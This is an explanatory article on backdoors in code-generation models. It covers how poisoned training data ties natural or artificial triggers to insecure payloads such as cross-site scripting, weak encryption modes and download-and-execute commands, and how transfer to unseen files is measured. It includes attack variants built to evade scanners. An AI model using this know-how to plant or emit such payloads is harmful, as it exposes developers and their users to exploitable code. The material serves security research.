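# Transfer of backdoor triggers in code-generation models to unseen files and contexts

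## What a backdoor in a code model is and what transfer means

A code-generating model is a language model that writes code, either by continuing a file a programmer has begun or by answering a request in plain language. A backdoor in such a model is a learned link between some feature of the input and harmful code in the output. The model writes code with a security hole or issues a harmful command when the feature is present, and behaves normally otherwise. The link usually comes from training examples. A developer's next file will almost never be one of them, so the danger of a backdoor depends on how widely the link holds in code outside those examples.

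### How training ties a context to an insecure choice

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A completion tool picks a likely token, appends it and repeats. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2021) studied a completion tool built on GPT-2. It used only the text before the cursor, so the imports, comments and licence header at the top of a file all affect the suggestions further down. A chat assistant works the same way, with the conversation as the preceding text and the answer as the continuation. An agent, meaning a model that can run commands and open files by itself, also receives whatever those commands return.

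Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the training text. This makes the tokens that programmers wrote more probable in the contexts where they wrote them. The procedure does not distinguish secure choices from insecure ones.

In an example from *TROJANPUZZLE* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023), a developer writing a web application in Flask, a Python framework, reaches the line where a function must render a page. A clean model, trained without poisoned data, typically suggests Flask's own rendering function, which by default neutralises any HTML that a visitor has typed into a form. The backdoored model suggests calling the underlying template engine directly, without that protection. The page still renders, so the developer may well notice nothing, but a visitor can now plant a script that runs in other visitors' browsers.

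This flaw, cross-site scripting, is number 79 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of software weakness types. According to MITRE's *CWE-79* entry, it arises when a product places user-controllable input in a web page for other users without first neutralising it, and the most common attack discloses private information from those users' cookies.

A model trained on unpoisoned code strongly favours the safe call. Aghakhani and colleagues found 1,345 files that use the safe call in one part of their Python dataset, but only seven occurrences of the insecure call across all 18,310 repositories. Their base model never produced the insecure call on the test prompts.

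The trigger is the context that a backdoored model has learned to respond to with an insecure suggestion. The payload is the insecure code it suggests, which Schuster and colleagues call the "bait". A poison sample is a training example that pairs the trigger with the payload. In the simplest case, it is an ordinary file in which the payload replaces the safe call. Training on such samples makes the model more likely to suggest the payload in that kind of context. The model uses the same parameters for every other file, so the change can also affect its suggestions in files that no attacker saw.

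In a backdoored code model, the insecure code depends on the trigger, so insecure output alone doesn't prove there is a backdoor. In *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation*, Basic and Giaretta (2026) reviewed 21 studies of vulnerabilities in model-written code, and 11 of them reported CWE-79 (cross-site scripting). Poisoning isn't needed to explain that result.

An attacker can put that dependence into a model through data poisoning or model poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, and model poisoning as one in which the adversary controls the model itself. Any owner of a public repository that ends up in a training corpus can attempt data poisoning. Model poisoning requires greater access, for example to the server that trains the model or the editor plugin that ships it. Definitions of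 the two differ slightly between papers. Schuster and colleagues count fine-tuning a finished model on poison samples as model poisoning, while Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, base the distinction on whether the attacker changes the training procedure.

An attacker who tampers with a model directly can test whether the backdoor transfers by trying it on fresh inputs before publishing the model, but one who plants training data can't. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) explicitly assumes an attacker who can run this test. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker knows neither the model's architecture nor the format in which it will later receive requests, so the backdoor is useless unless it carries over to conditions the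 attacker could not plan for. The threat model in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) also includes the case where the person who trains the model on poisoned data means no harm.

### Natural and artificial triggers

An attacker who only plants training data cannot control what developers type later. Schuster and colleagues therefore conclude that such an attacker cannot use arbitrary triggers and must find ones that already occur where programmers make security-sensitive choices, such as a call to an encryption library or the point where a Flask function is about to render a page. Other natural triggers identify whose code it is. A copyright line can point to a company, an unusual import to a single project, and an author's name and email address to one developer.

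Artificial triggers are features that someone inserts on purpose. Bullwinkel and colleagues used the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and Hu and colleagues used a row of ten unusual Unicode full stops. Source code allows fewer choices, because the program must still compile and behave as before, or automated tools will filter out the trigger. The 2026 paper *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* describes dead code, which has no effect on the program's result, as an early solution.

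An artificial string almost never appears by chance, so an attacker has to put it into the model's input, for example through the prompt or a web page that an agent reads. A natural trigger can appear in the course of normal work without the attacker's help. Hu and colleagues tested file paths that contain a company's name, which the victim's own machine supplies. Fendley and colleagues use the term "identity trigger" for cases like this, where the attacker modifies nothing at test time.

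Older definitions fit natural triggers badly. NIST, writing about predictive systems such as classifiers, lists control of both training and test data as a requirement for backdoor attacks. In its glossary, it adds that a trigger must be rare in normal operation so that users do not become suspicious. The Flask context is common, which is why an attacker would choose it.

The trigger also has no exact boundary. Fendley and colleagues separate concrete triggers, such as a fixed string, from meta-triggers, which are concepts, and "a Flask function about to render a page" is closer to a concept. But particular strings often appear with it. Of the 1,345 files with the safe call, 1,319 also had an import line containing the word "render". A model trained on poisoned versions of such files might react to the import, the shape of the function, or a mixture of the two. The trigger a model learns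 can therefore differ from the one the experimenter describes, and tests on the original kind of file will not reveal the difference.

### Four kinds of transfer

Bullwinkel and colleagues write a backdoor as a conditional rule. For input x, output y and trigger T,

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise,

where p_t is the harmful behaviour and p_b the baseline. The formula covers every input with T in it, including all those absent from training. Real models may fall short of that, or go beyond it. Transfer means that the trigger causes the payload in inputs that were not in the poison samples, and those inputs can differ from the samples in four ways that are worth keeping apart.

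The smallest degree of transfer is to a new file that contains the same trigger. For example, another developer might write a different Flask application, with its own page names and variables, and reach the same point in the code. *Kerkoporta* (2026) sets up the equivalent for coding agents, using tasks in five open-source repositories. The agent encounters the trigger either as a filename in a directory listing or as text inside a file, and each task also has a matched run without the trigger.

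Transfer is harder when the trigger is altered, for example when the Flask import takes an unfamiliar form or a fixed phrase is missing a word. Success with the original trigger gives little information about whether an altered one will work. *Lilith* (2026), a study of triggers that change between training and use, criticizes earlier attacks because their reported success mostly measured activation by the exact trigger.

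In transfer to a new task or format, the situation stays the same but its presentation changes. For example, the poison samples might be code files, but the user later asks a chat assistant for a profile page or tells an agent to add one to a project.

In the remaining kind, the prompt names a new organisation or purpose. For example, the request is for the same profile page, but for a hospital instead of a shop. This goes beyond rewording because a name belongs to a class of similar names, and the model may respond to the class. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, includes triggers of this sort. Its test word, "Joe Biden", never occurs in the training data.

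The expected behaviour in each case depends on what the model learned from the poison samples. It might have memorised them, in which case it would reproduce the payload when an input closely matches one. Or it might have learned a rule that links the payload to a feature the samples share.

| What changes | If the model only memorised the samples | If the model learned a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same trigger, new file | Payload appears mainly in files that closely resemble a sample | Payload appears in unrelated files too |
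| Altered trigger | Success falls as the wording departs from the samples | Payload survives any change that leaves the learned feature in place |
| New task or format | Payload stays tied to the format of the samples | Payload carries over if the rule concerns the situation and not the layout |
| New organisation or purpose | Only names from the samples work | Other names of the same class work if the rule is broad, and none do if it is narrow |

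Schuster and colleagues ran a small check of this kind by hand. They had used the names of a project's modules as triggers and worried that the model would respond only to the specific lines containing those names in the poison samples. They added a new file to the project, with the names in lines that the poison samples did not contain. The model still suggested the payload, so it had not merely memorised the exact lines from the poison samples.

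Rule learning is harder to pin down because many rules fit the same samples, and a model may learn an odd one. Lelle's experiment tests this unusually directly, although its model wrote no code and only classified prompts as benign or attempted attacks. All poison samples opened with the same citation of a numbered internet standard, an RFC. After training, a citation of any RFC set off the payload in 96% of tests on average, while citations with the same structure that named other bodies' documents did so in 17%. The model had therefore learned to respond to roughly one token, "RFC", rather than to the exact phrase or to technical citations in general. A small Llama model trained on the same trigger responded to the word "per" instead. A second trigger, made of ordinary English words, produced a backdoor that depended on several words together. It still worked after some words were substituted,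 but not after the capitalisation changed.

If a model doesn't produce the payload when the trigger is altered once, that is weak evidence that it memorised the trigger, because the alteration may have removed the one token that mattered. Identifying the rule the model follows requires varying the trigger in several ways and checking which changes stop the payload.

The two accounts are compatible. Bullwinkel and colleagues got backdoored models to print their own training data, and the models reproduced poisoned samples more precisely and in greater variety than clean ones. Models of the same kind also responded to fragments of the trigger in prompts they had not been trained on. In the smallest model, one of the trigger's five tokens was enough about half the time, though the payload there was a fixed hostile sentence, not code. The models' internals suggest how both can happen. The trigger's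 tokens interacted mostly with each other and only weakly with the rest of the prompt, as if the model processed the trigger separately. If so, changing the surrounding file should have little effect. The separation was less clean when the payload was insecure code, as one would expect, since the code still has to fit the request.

In a test by Aghakhani and colleagues with a different weakness, path traversal, the simplest attack worked on 72.5% of unseen prompts after two passes over the training data and on 45% after ten. They found this surprising. They point out that large models memorise rare training examples, and one would expect repeated passes to strengthen a backdoor that relies on this memory. Perhaps the later passes fit the individual samples more closely at the expense of what the samples have in common, but the experiment does not establish that.

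### Reaching far without firing everywhere

A backdoor that produced its payload in every file would soon attract attention. Hu and colleagues write that an attacker needs the learned behaviour to be general enough to transfer across contexts and specific enough not to activate on clean inputs. *ToxScreen* likewise treats a backdoor as stealthy only if the payload appears for the intended trigger and nothing else.

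These demands can conflict. The Llama model that reacted to "per" had generalised to nearly any opening that began with that word, which people also use in ordinary writing. A broader learned feature covers more new inputs, including more that the attacker did not mean to affect. For attacks on a single project, Schuster and colleagues addressed this by using two kinds of training examples. Some paired the project's identifying features with the insecure completion, while others showed the same coding situation without those features, followed by a secure completion. Without the secure examples, training would not have taught the model that the project's name was relevant.

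A backdoor can sometimes generalize to new inputs and still stay inactive on ordinary ones. In the largest agent that Hu and colleagues trained, with 4 billion parameters, 92.7% of prompts with file paths absent from the poison samples produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts. The rate was 0.0% on ordinary shell tasks without a trigger. A company name inside a path makes this combination easy because many new inputs can contain the name and most others lack it, whereas the condition "about to render a page" has no such clear boundary.

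Where the boundary is unclear, the same event can count as a success or a mistake. Suppose the Flask backdoor also produces its payload in an application built with another web framework. An attacker who wants as many vulnerable websites as possible would count this as successful transfer, but one who meant to reach a single company would count it as a false activation that gives someone else a chance to discover the backdoor.

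## How transfer is measured

A test of transfer has to show that the trigger causes the payload outside the poison samples. The experimenter sets aside inputs that contain the trigger and cuts each one off just before the line where the programmer must choose between secure and insecure code. The model completes the code, and the experimenter checks the completions for the payload, then runs the same inputs through a clean model for comparison. Each step involves decisions that can change the result by tens of percentage points, so success rates from different papers are rarely directly comparable.

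### Which inputs count as unseen

Aghakhani and colleagues searched their dataset for files containing the secure call and reserved 40 of them to test each weakness. They made no poison samples from these held-out files, but a held-out file can still be very close to the training data.

The test closest to the poisoned training data uses a new file from a repository that also supplied a base file, an ordinary file that the attacker turned into a poison sample. The two files probably share imports, naming habits and copied code, so a payload in the new file is weak evidence that the backdoor transfers to other people's projects. A file from a new repository removes most of that overlap. With a new library, such as Django in place of Flask, the programmer faces the same decision but the function names differ, so a model that learned to react to particular names should not produce the payload.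 A new language removes most of the remaining shared tokens, so a payload there would suggest that the model had linked it to the task of rendering a page rather than to any particular string. A backdoor that doesn't transfer to a new language could still be harmful, since many people write Flask applications in Python.

Schuster and colleagues randomly split 3,400 repositories into 2,800 for training and 300 each for validation and testing, so their general test files came from projects that had contributed nothing to the poison. Aghakhani and colleagues also split by repository, but they drew their test files and the base files for the poison from the same part of the split. The test files were therefore separate from the clean training data, but not necessarily from the poison. For path traversal, that part of the split held only 88 suitable files. They used 40 for testing and ten as base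 files, so some test files may well have come from the same repositories as base files.

Splitting by repository isn't sufficient either, because programmers copy files between projects. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (2018) examined this problem for models of code in general and addressed it by keeping exactly one file from each cluster of near-duplicates. Suppose that 10 of the 40 files in a transfer test are near-copies of base files, and that the model reproduces the payload from memory in all 10 and also produces it in 6 of the other 30. The measured transfer rate is 40%, but the rate in new code is 20%.

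Leakage can also make an attack appear less successful. If the pretraining data included a test file with its original secure line, the model may reproduce that line from memory. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote their test problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to problems from many existing sources.

With synthetic inputs, the experimenter can control more directly how much the test prompts differ from the poison. Hu and colleagues had one language model write both the poison documents and the test prompts, but from separate lists of domains, topics and styles, and with separate file paths. They also ran the test with paths taken from the poison, which shows how much a familiar path contributes. Because the same model wrote both sets, they might still share turns of phrase. For this reason, Tran, Boshmaf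 and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, used scripts both from the generated collection that supplied their training data and from public repositories.

### Where to cut the file

Aghakhani and colleagues deleted the secure call and everything after it, so the model received the imports, any earlier functions and the beginning of the current one. Cutting even a few characters later would spoil the test, because the start of a function's name largely determines the rest.

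Schuster and colleagues could not find enough test files, so they took lines that choose an encryption mode or a protocol version from the test repositories and inserted them at random positions in 1,500 test files. This gives a large sample but puts many of the lines where no programmer would have written them. In their case studies on unmodified projects, they counted only the first such line in each file, because the model generally repeats whatever the user chose earlier and results on later lines would mostly reflect that choice.

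### Counting successes

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, define two measures with one formula. For a set D of test inputs,

Rate(D) = (number of inputs in D on which the model produces the payload) / (number of inputs in D).

If every input contains the trigger, this is the attack success rate. If none does, it is the false activation rate.

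The formula assumes one output per input, but there are several ways to decide from a model's token probabilities whether an attack succeeded. Schuster and colleagues use the probabilities directly. Their top-1 rate is the share of test files in which the payload is the model's highest-ranked suggestion, and their top-5 rate is the share in which it is among the first five. Model confidence is the probability the model assigns to the payload, averaged over the files. In one file, before any poisoning, their model assigned a probability of 91.7% to the usual encryption mode and 3.8% to the insecure one. The insecure mode already ranked second, so it would have counted as a top-5 success without an attack.

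Confidence figures also depend on which suggestions the experimenter keeps. Schuster and colleagues removed suggestions that did not fit the variable's type and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%, as an editor with a built-in code checker might do. This raises the confidence of every remaining suggestion.

Most later work samples completions instead. The relevant measure is then attack@k, the share of test prompts for which at least one of k completions contains the payload. If each completion independently contains it with probability p, then

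attack@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 5% of a model's completions contain the payload, attack@10 is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, and attack@50 is about 92%. The increase comes only from sampling more completions from the same model.

The measures can give very different results for the same model. Suppose a poisoned model gives the payload a probability of 45% and the safe call 55% in every test file. The top-1 rate is then 0%, confidence is 45%, and attack@10 is 99.7%. Attack@1 is the natural measure for a developer who accepts a single suggestion. Hu and colleagues chose 32 attempts, reasoning that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

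Estimating attack@k takes some care. Chen and colleagues, who worked on the equivalent measure for correct programs, called pass@k, generated more completions than they needed. With n completions for a prompt, of which c succeed, they calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and average over prompts. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that k completions picked at random all fail. Putting the observed share c/n into the simpler formula gives a biased estimate. If one of ten completions contains the payload, the prompt is a success at k = 10 by definition, but the simpler formula gives 65%. Aghakhani and colleagues generated 50 completions and looked at the first k. This is correct on average but noisier for small k, because it ignores the remaining completions.

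The 5% example also assumed that all prompts are alike. If the payload appeared every time on 5% of prompts and never on the others, attack@1 would still be 5%, but so would attack@10. Real models fall between these two cases. The largest agent that Hu and colleagues trained produced the payload in 50.9% of single attempts on prompts with the company's name in a path. If that chance had been the same for every prompt, practically all prompts would have produced the payload within 32 attempts, but only 92.7% did. Some prompts evidently produce it much less often than others, and an average over completions hides this difference.

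### The choice of temperature

When sampling, a model divides its raw score for each token by a temperature T before converting the scores to probabilities. A low T makes the model pick the highest-scoring token almost every time, while a high T makes other tokens more likely.

A higher sampling temperature can raise or lower an attack's measured success rate. If the payload is the model's most likely output, a higher temperature makes it appear less often. Wang and colleagues saw this in models that summarise code. When they poisoned only 0.05% of the training data, success fell as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.2, and for some triggers it nearly halved. At higher poisoning rates, the temperature barely mattered. If the payload is a less likely output, a higher temperature makes it more likely to appear at least once in many samples. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern for correct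 programs, with one model doing best at a temperature of 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred.

Aghakhani and colleagues sampled at temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 and reported the highest of the three rates, which they describe as standard practice for code models. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. For example, if the true rate is 40% at all three temperatures and each run uses 40 prompts, each measured rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. If the runs were independent, the highest rate would average about 47%. Reusing the same prompts makes the runs' results more similar, which reduces this upward bias but doesn't reverse it.

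Taking the maximum also changes what the result measures. If the three rates were 20%, 30% and 40%, the reported rate would be 40%, but a developer whose editor uses the first setting would face a 20% risk. An attack@k curve may also use different temperatures at different values of k, so its two ends may describe differently configured tools. An experimenter can avoid the bias by choosing the temperature on separate prompts or publishing all three rates. The clean model's rate needs to be calculated the same way, because taking the highest of three rates raises it too.

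### Deciding whether the payload is there

Exact-payload scoring searches each completion for the code the attacker planted. Aghakhani and colleagues counted a success in their SQL injection test only if the query had the particular quoting flaw of the poison samples, and ignored other injectable queries. The method takes little computation and ties the output closely to the attack, but it can miss a payload that the model has rewritten and count one that would not run. Hu and colleagues allowed for small variations in their payload, a command that downloads a script and executes it, and used another language model to check whether a sample of the matches would work as written. In their stronger poisoning design, 98.5% of the sampled commands passed this check for the company-name trigger, and 93.7% for the row of Unicode full stops.

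Exact matching is of little use for the more distant levels of transfer, because a Flask payload cannot appear literally in a program written in another language. The test needs a broader definition of insecure code, such as the one provided by static analysers, which examine source code without running it. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes three that researchers often use. Bandit turns a Python program into a syntax tree and runs security checks on it. Semgrep applies rules that follow the syntax of the source code. CodeQL stores the program in a database and can trace data across functions, for example from a web form to the page that displays it.

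Static analyzers often misjudge whether a program is secure. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), reviewers labeled 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, each for one target weakness. CodeQL found 34% of the vulnerable programs, and 67% of its warnings were correct. Semgrep found 54%, and 52% of its warnings were correct. Semgrep still rated 60% of the programs secure, almost identical to the reviewers' 61%, because its missed vulnerabilities and false warnings nearly cancelled out. An analyzer can therefore get the total right even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong.

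Errors like these distort a transfer test in a predictable way. If an analyser catches a share r of vulnerable programs and wrongly flags a share f of secure ones, a true rate p appears as

measured rate = r·p + f·(1 − p).

The figures for CodeQL imply a false-positive rate, f, of about 11%. A model that never wrote the flaw would therefore score 11%, and one that always wrote it would score 34%, which is the analyser's detection rate, r. If the analyser makes the same errors in each condition, the measured differences between conditions are r − f times their true size, or about a quarter.

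An analyser may do much better on a single well-known payload. Aghakhani and colleagues found that one existing Semgrep rule caught every poison file in which their Flask payload was not hidden. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), a manual check of 40 outputs disagreed with CodeQL on only three. That study used 41 rules, 12 of them specific to its test scenarios, which may explain the better agreement. However, 40 outputs is a small sample.

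Running an exploit gives the most direct evidence, because a successful attack shows that the code is exploitable. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) studied programs that passed both Bandit and Semgrep but failed when an AI agent generated attacks and ran them in isolated containers. A failed attack may only mean that the attack was badly written. The method also requires a program that runs, and a single completed function often won't run without the rest of its project.

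### One analyser in two roles

Tran and colleagues used CodeQL to sort generated scripts into vulnerable and secure ones, trained their model on the sorted scripts, and then used CodeQL again to score the test. They argue that using a single tool throughout avoids bias from switching tools, and it does keep the definition of "vulnerable" constant.

It also makes the test partly circular. If CodeQL wrongly flags a harmless pattern, that pattern enters the training data as vulnerable code. The model learns to write it when the trigger is present, and CodeQL then counts it as a success. Flaws that CodeQL misses enter the training data as secure code, and CodeQL misses them again in the outputs without the trigger. A high score still shows that the trigger controls whether CodeQL raises a warning, which is evidence of transfer. Measuring how often an attacker could exploit the resulting code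 requires a different analyser, human reviewers or actual exploits.

### The four comparisons

To identify a backdoor, the experimenter needs results from the poisoned and the clean model, each with and without the trigger. The numbers here are invented:

| | Poisoned model | Clean model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With trigger | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Without trigger | 15% | 5% | 10 points |

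The net effect is

(poisoned − clean, with trigger) − (poisoned − clean, without trigger) = 50 − 10 = 40 points.

The attack success rate is 60%, and the clean model's rate on the same prompts is 10%. An attack success rate below the clean model's rate cannot count as an effect of the poisoning. Before any poisoning, the base model that Aghakhani and colleagues used produced the path traversal payload in at least one of 50 completions on 12.5% of the test prompts.

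The 15% is the false activation rate. If it had also been 60%, poisoning would have made the model insecure in general, and the trigger would have had no visible role. The remaining 5% shows how much of the false activation existed before the attack, and whether the two sets of prompts were equally risky to begin with, which they often are not. In one test by Tran and colleagues, CodeQL flagged path traversal in 15.7% of the unpoisoned model's outputs on prompts with the trigger and 29.3% on prompts without it. Comparing only the poisoned model's two rates would have hidden that difference.

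The net effect shouldn't replace the four rates, because it can be close to zero even when an untargeted attack makes insecure code more common everywhere.

The clean model should be trained in the same way as the poisoned model, but without the poison. Hu and colleagues trained such models from the start. Aghakhani and colleagues took their payload baseline from the model before fine-tuning, so any change caused by ordinary fine-tuning would count as part of the attack.

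Prompts without the trigger should match those with it in the same way. For their Unicode trigger, Hu and colleagues kept the task and replaced the trigger with a neutral identifier. Their company-name trigger appeared in requests to set up a system, some of which mentioned a remote setup script. The trigger-free comparison they describe used ordinary shell tasks instead. Setup requests with a different name in the path would have separated the effect of the name from the effect of the request.

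Natural triggers make matching even harder, because removing the trigger may also remove the context in which the payload could appear. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) used a Flask import as the trigger, and every program in one test set contained it. The paper therefore had to measure the false activation rate on a separate set of 28 programs without that import.

### How many prompts are enough

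With 16 successes on 40 prompts, the attack success rate is 40%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 26% to 55%. This is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate p̂ on n prompts, with z = 1.96, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With the same rate on 160 prompts, the interval would be 33% to 48%. Halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many prompts.

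The more familiar formula, p̂ ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives almost the same interval as Wilson's for 16 out of 40, but it is unreliable near zero, where false activation rates usually lie. For no activations in 28 prompts, it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval extends to 12%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found the familiar formula's intervals too narrow even with 100 questions. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

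Sampling more completions per prompt doesn't replace testing more prompts, because 50 completions for each of 40 prompts give 2,000 outputs but cover only 40 situations. Prompts from the same repository are also not fully independent. According to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), accounting for groups of related questions can more than triple the standard error. Tripling the standard error reduces precision as much as discarding eight-ninths of the questions.

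The net effect combines four uncertain rates, so it is less certain than any of them. In the invented example, with 40 separate prompts for each rate, the 40-point effect has a margin of about 22 points either way. Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces this margin.

None of these intervals accounts for random variation between training runs. Hu and colleagues trained each poisoned model three times with different random seeds. For their middle-sized agent and the company-name trigger, the final success rate within 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. They tested each run on nearly 1,000 prompts, which gave each rate a margin of error of about three percentage points. If they had trained the model only once, they could have reported either extreme with that same margin.

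## Poisoned completion models tested on unseen files

The first tests of transfer in code generation used models that complete a programmer's file. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants the payload in everybody's code, and the trigger is the coding situation itself, such as choosing an encryption mode or returning a web page. Most of the evidence comes from two studies of models that are now old, one by Schuster and colleagues (2021) and one by Aghakhani and colleagues (released in 2023, published in 2024). In both studies, the payload appeared in unseen files, at rates from almost zero to 100%. Much of that variation comes from how the researchers built their tests.

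### One insecure word in GPT-2 and Pythia

Schuster and colleagues attacked two code-completion models, GPT-2 and Pythia. GPT-2 reads code as plain text. Pythia, which Microsoft had shipped in an extension for its Visual Studio editor, reads a program's syntax tree and predicts only attributes, the names that follow a dot.

The attack used three insecure suggestions. The first is ECB, an encryption mode that handles each block of data separately, so identical blocks stay recognisable after encryption. The second is SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections that lets an attacker between the two parties steal passwords. Its name in Python is one digit shorter than that of the most common safe option, so a developer could easily accept it. The third is a low number of hashing rounds for turning a password into an encryption key. The usual advice is at least 1,000 rounds, because fewer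 make passwords easier to guess. Pythia could not be tested on this last suggestion because it completes only attributes, not numbers.

For model poisoning, the researchers trained a finished model further on poison files. For data poisoning, they added the poison files for all the payloads to the ordinary training corpus and trained a new model from scratch. They then tested each model on the 1,500 test files with inserted lines.

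The table gives the share of test files in which the payload was the model's first suggestion, with its average confidence in the payload in brackets. The numbers come from the version published at the USENIX Security conference and differ from those in the preprint.

| Model and payload | Before poisoning | Model poisoning | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 0.0% (7.8%) | 100.0% (100.0%) | 100.0% (88.2%) |
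| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 2.2% (21.4%) | 93.0% (91.5%) | 90.5% (60.9%) |
| GPT-2, few hashing rounds | 0.6% (8.0%) | 100.0% (100.0%) | 77.4% (24.5%) |
| Pythia, ECB | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.1% (0.4%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 0.0% (0.0%) | 92.7% (87.6%) | 39.5% (36.9%) |

For GPT-2, these effects are very large. For hashing under data poisoning, however, the payload ranked first in 77.4% of files with an average confidence of only 24.5%, because the remaining probability is spread over many other numbers, each of which can be unlikely. An editor that always offers the top suggestion would show the insecure number in about three out of four files, while one that samples a single completion would show it in about one out of four.

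Pythia learned to suggest SSLv3 but almost never put ECB first. Model poisoning did move ECB up Pythia's list, placing it among the top five suggestions in every test file, compared with 72.8% before. Judged only by top-five rates, the attack would have looked completely successful. For GPT-2, the top-five rate for ECB was already 100% before the attack. Schuster and colleagues do not explain why Pythia so rarely ranked ECB first, but general resistance to poisoning cannot be the reason, because the same model learned to suggest SSLv3.

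False activations are hard to define in an untargeted attack because there is no ordinary trigger-free version of the same situation. Schuster and colleagues approximated one by inserting lines that use the same encryption or connection module for another purpose and checking whether the models still predicted the right attribute. After data poisoning, the average share of correct first suggestions fell from 41% to 29% for the connection module and from 60% to 50% for the encryption module. These averages include their targeted attacks, which aim at a single project. After model poisoning, the share for the connection module fell only from 37% to 34%, and the share for the encryption module rose to almost 100%, possibly because the attackers had added examples of other attributes to protect the model's accuracy. Poisoning therefore reduced accuracy in some contexts similar to the trigger,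 but it did not make the models suggest the payload every time the module appeared.

### Inserted lines and real files

The main test placed trigger lines in randomly chosen files, and GPT-2 suggested ECB first in all 1,500. This is good evidence that the surrounding code hardly matters and that the model had not tied the payload to the files used as poison. But the trigger lines themselves probably varied little. About 95% of the Python code in the training corpus refers to the connection module by its standard name, so the text just before the choice is nearly the same in the poison and the test. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the backdoor transfers to new ways of writing the line.

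Another, less obvious problem is that the researchers made the untargeted poison files the same way as the test files, by inserting such lines at random positions in ordinary files. In both sets, unlike in real code, nothing before the security decision leads up to it. A model could in principle learn to suggest ECB when an encryption line looks out of place. In a real file, the imports, the helper functions and the programmer's earlier choices all affect the next suggestion, and some of them would favour the safe option.

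Case studies on unmodified code partly address this worry. Schuster and colleagues applied untargeted model poisoning to GPT-2 and tested it on three real projects from their test repositories: a remote-control program, a music downloader and a library for building web interfaces. In each project, the payload was never the model's first suggestion before poisoning and always was afterward. The model's confidence in the payload rose from 3.8% to 100% in the two projects where the code sets an encryption mode, and from 6.0% to 100% in the one where it sets a protocol version.

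So the backdoor did not depend on out-of-place lines. However, this evidence covers only three projects. If each counts as one trial, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of projects affected runs from 44% to 100%. The researchers had also picked projects with more than 30 files and a recognisable house style, because they used the same three for their targeted attacks. The case studies used only model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training. For data poisoning, the only results are those on inserted lines.

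### Whole function calls in web code

Aghakhani and colleagues, by contrast, tested only on real code, cut off where a programmer had written the secure call, which left them with a small sample. They also wanted payloads longer than one word, since newer tools complete several lines at once.

Their dataset came from 18,310 public repositories and held 614,901 Python files after they removed duplicates. The model was CodeGen, an openly released family from Salesforce, in its version with 350 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on 80,000 files, 160 of which (0.2%) were poisoned, and all 160 came from just ten base files. Each attack aimed at one of four weaknesses, with 40 held-out files for testing:

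- cross-site scripting (CWE-79), the Flask page-rendering example;
- path traversal (CWE-22), where a web application sends a file without checking that it lies in the permitted folder;
- deserialization of untrusted data (CWE-502), where a program reads a configuration file in a way that lets the file run commands;
- SQL injection (CWE-89), where stray quotation marks in a database query cancel its protection against malicious input.

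Aghakhani and colleagues compared three variants of the attack. SIMPLE follows Schuster and colleagues and leaves the payload in plain view in the poison samples. COVERT also includes the whole payload but is designed to get past automated code scanners. TROJANPUZZLE never includes the whole payload in the samples. The results are averages over the four weaknesses and over checkpoints after one, two and three passes through the training data. The last row averages the rates they measured in the model before any fine-tuning.

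| | attack@10 | attack@50 |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 41.88% | 56.88% |
| COVERT | 41.25% | 54.58% |
| TROJANPUZZLE | 20.42% | 38.54% |
| Base model | 3.75% | 5.6% |

The base model produced the payload for only two of the weaknesses. For path traversal, its rate was 12.5% within both ten and 50 completions. For SQL injection, it was 2.5% within ten and 10% within 50.

Ten ordinary files, copied and altered, were enough to make the model insert a specific insecure call into code the attacker had never seen. But the attack succeeded within 50 completions on only 56.88% of prompts, so roughly four in ten never produced the payload. If every prompt had been equally susceptible, the 41.88% rate within ten completions would have risen to about 93% within 50. Some of the gap comes from averaging easy and hard weaknesses together, and some from differences between files.

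The difference between 42% and the earlier study's 100% does not show that transfer became weaker, because the tests differed. GPT-2 only had to predict a name after the rest of the line had been written, and a code checker had removed the options that did not fit. CodeGen had to generate the insecure approach without this help, including a correct call of several tokens. Schuster and colleagues also used 800 different files for each payload, compared with ten in the CodeGen study. The models and training corpora also differed, so no one can say how much each difference matters.

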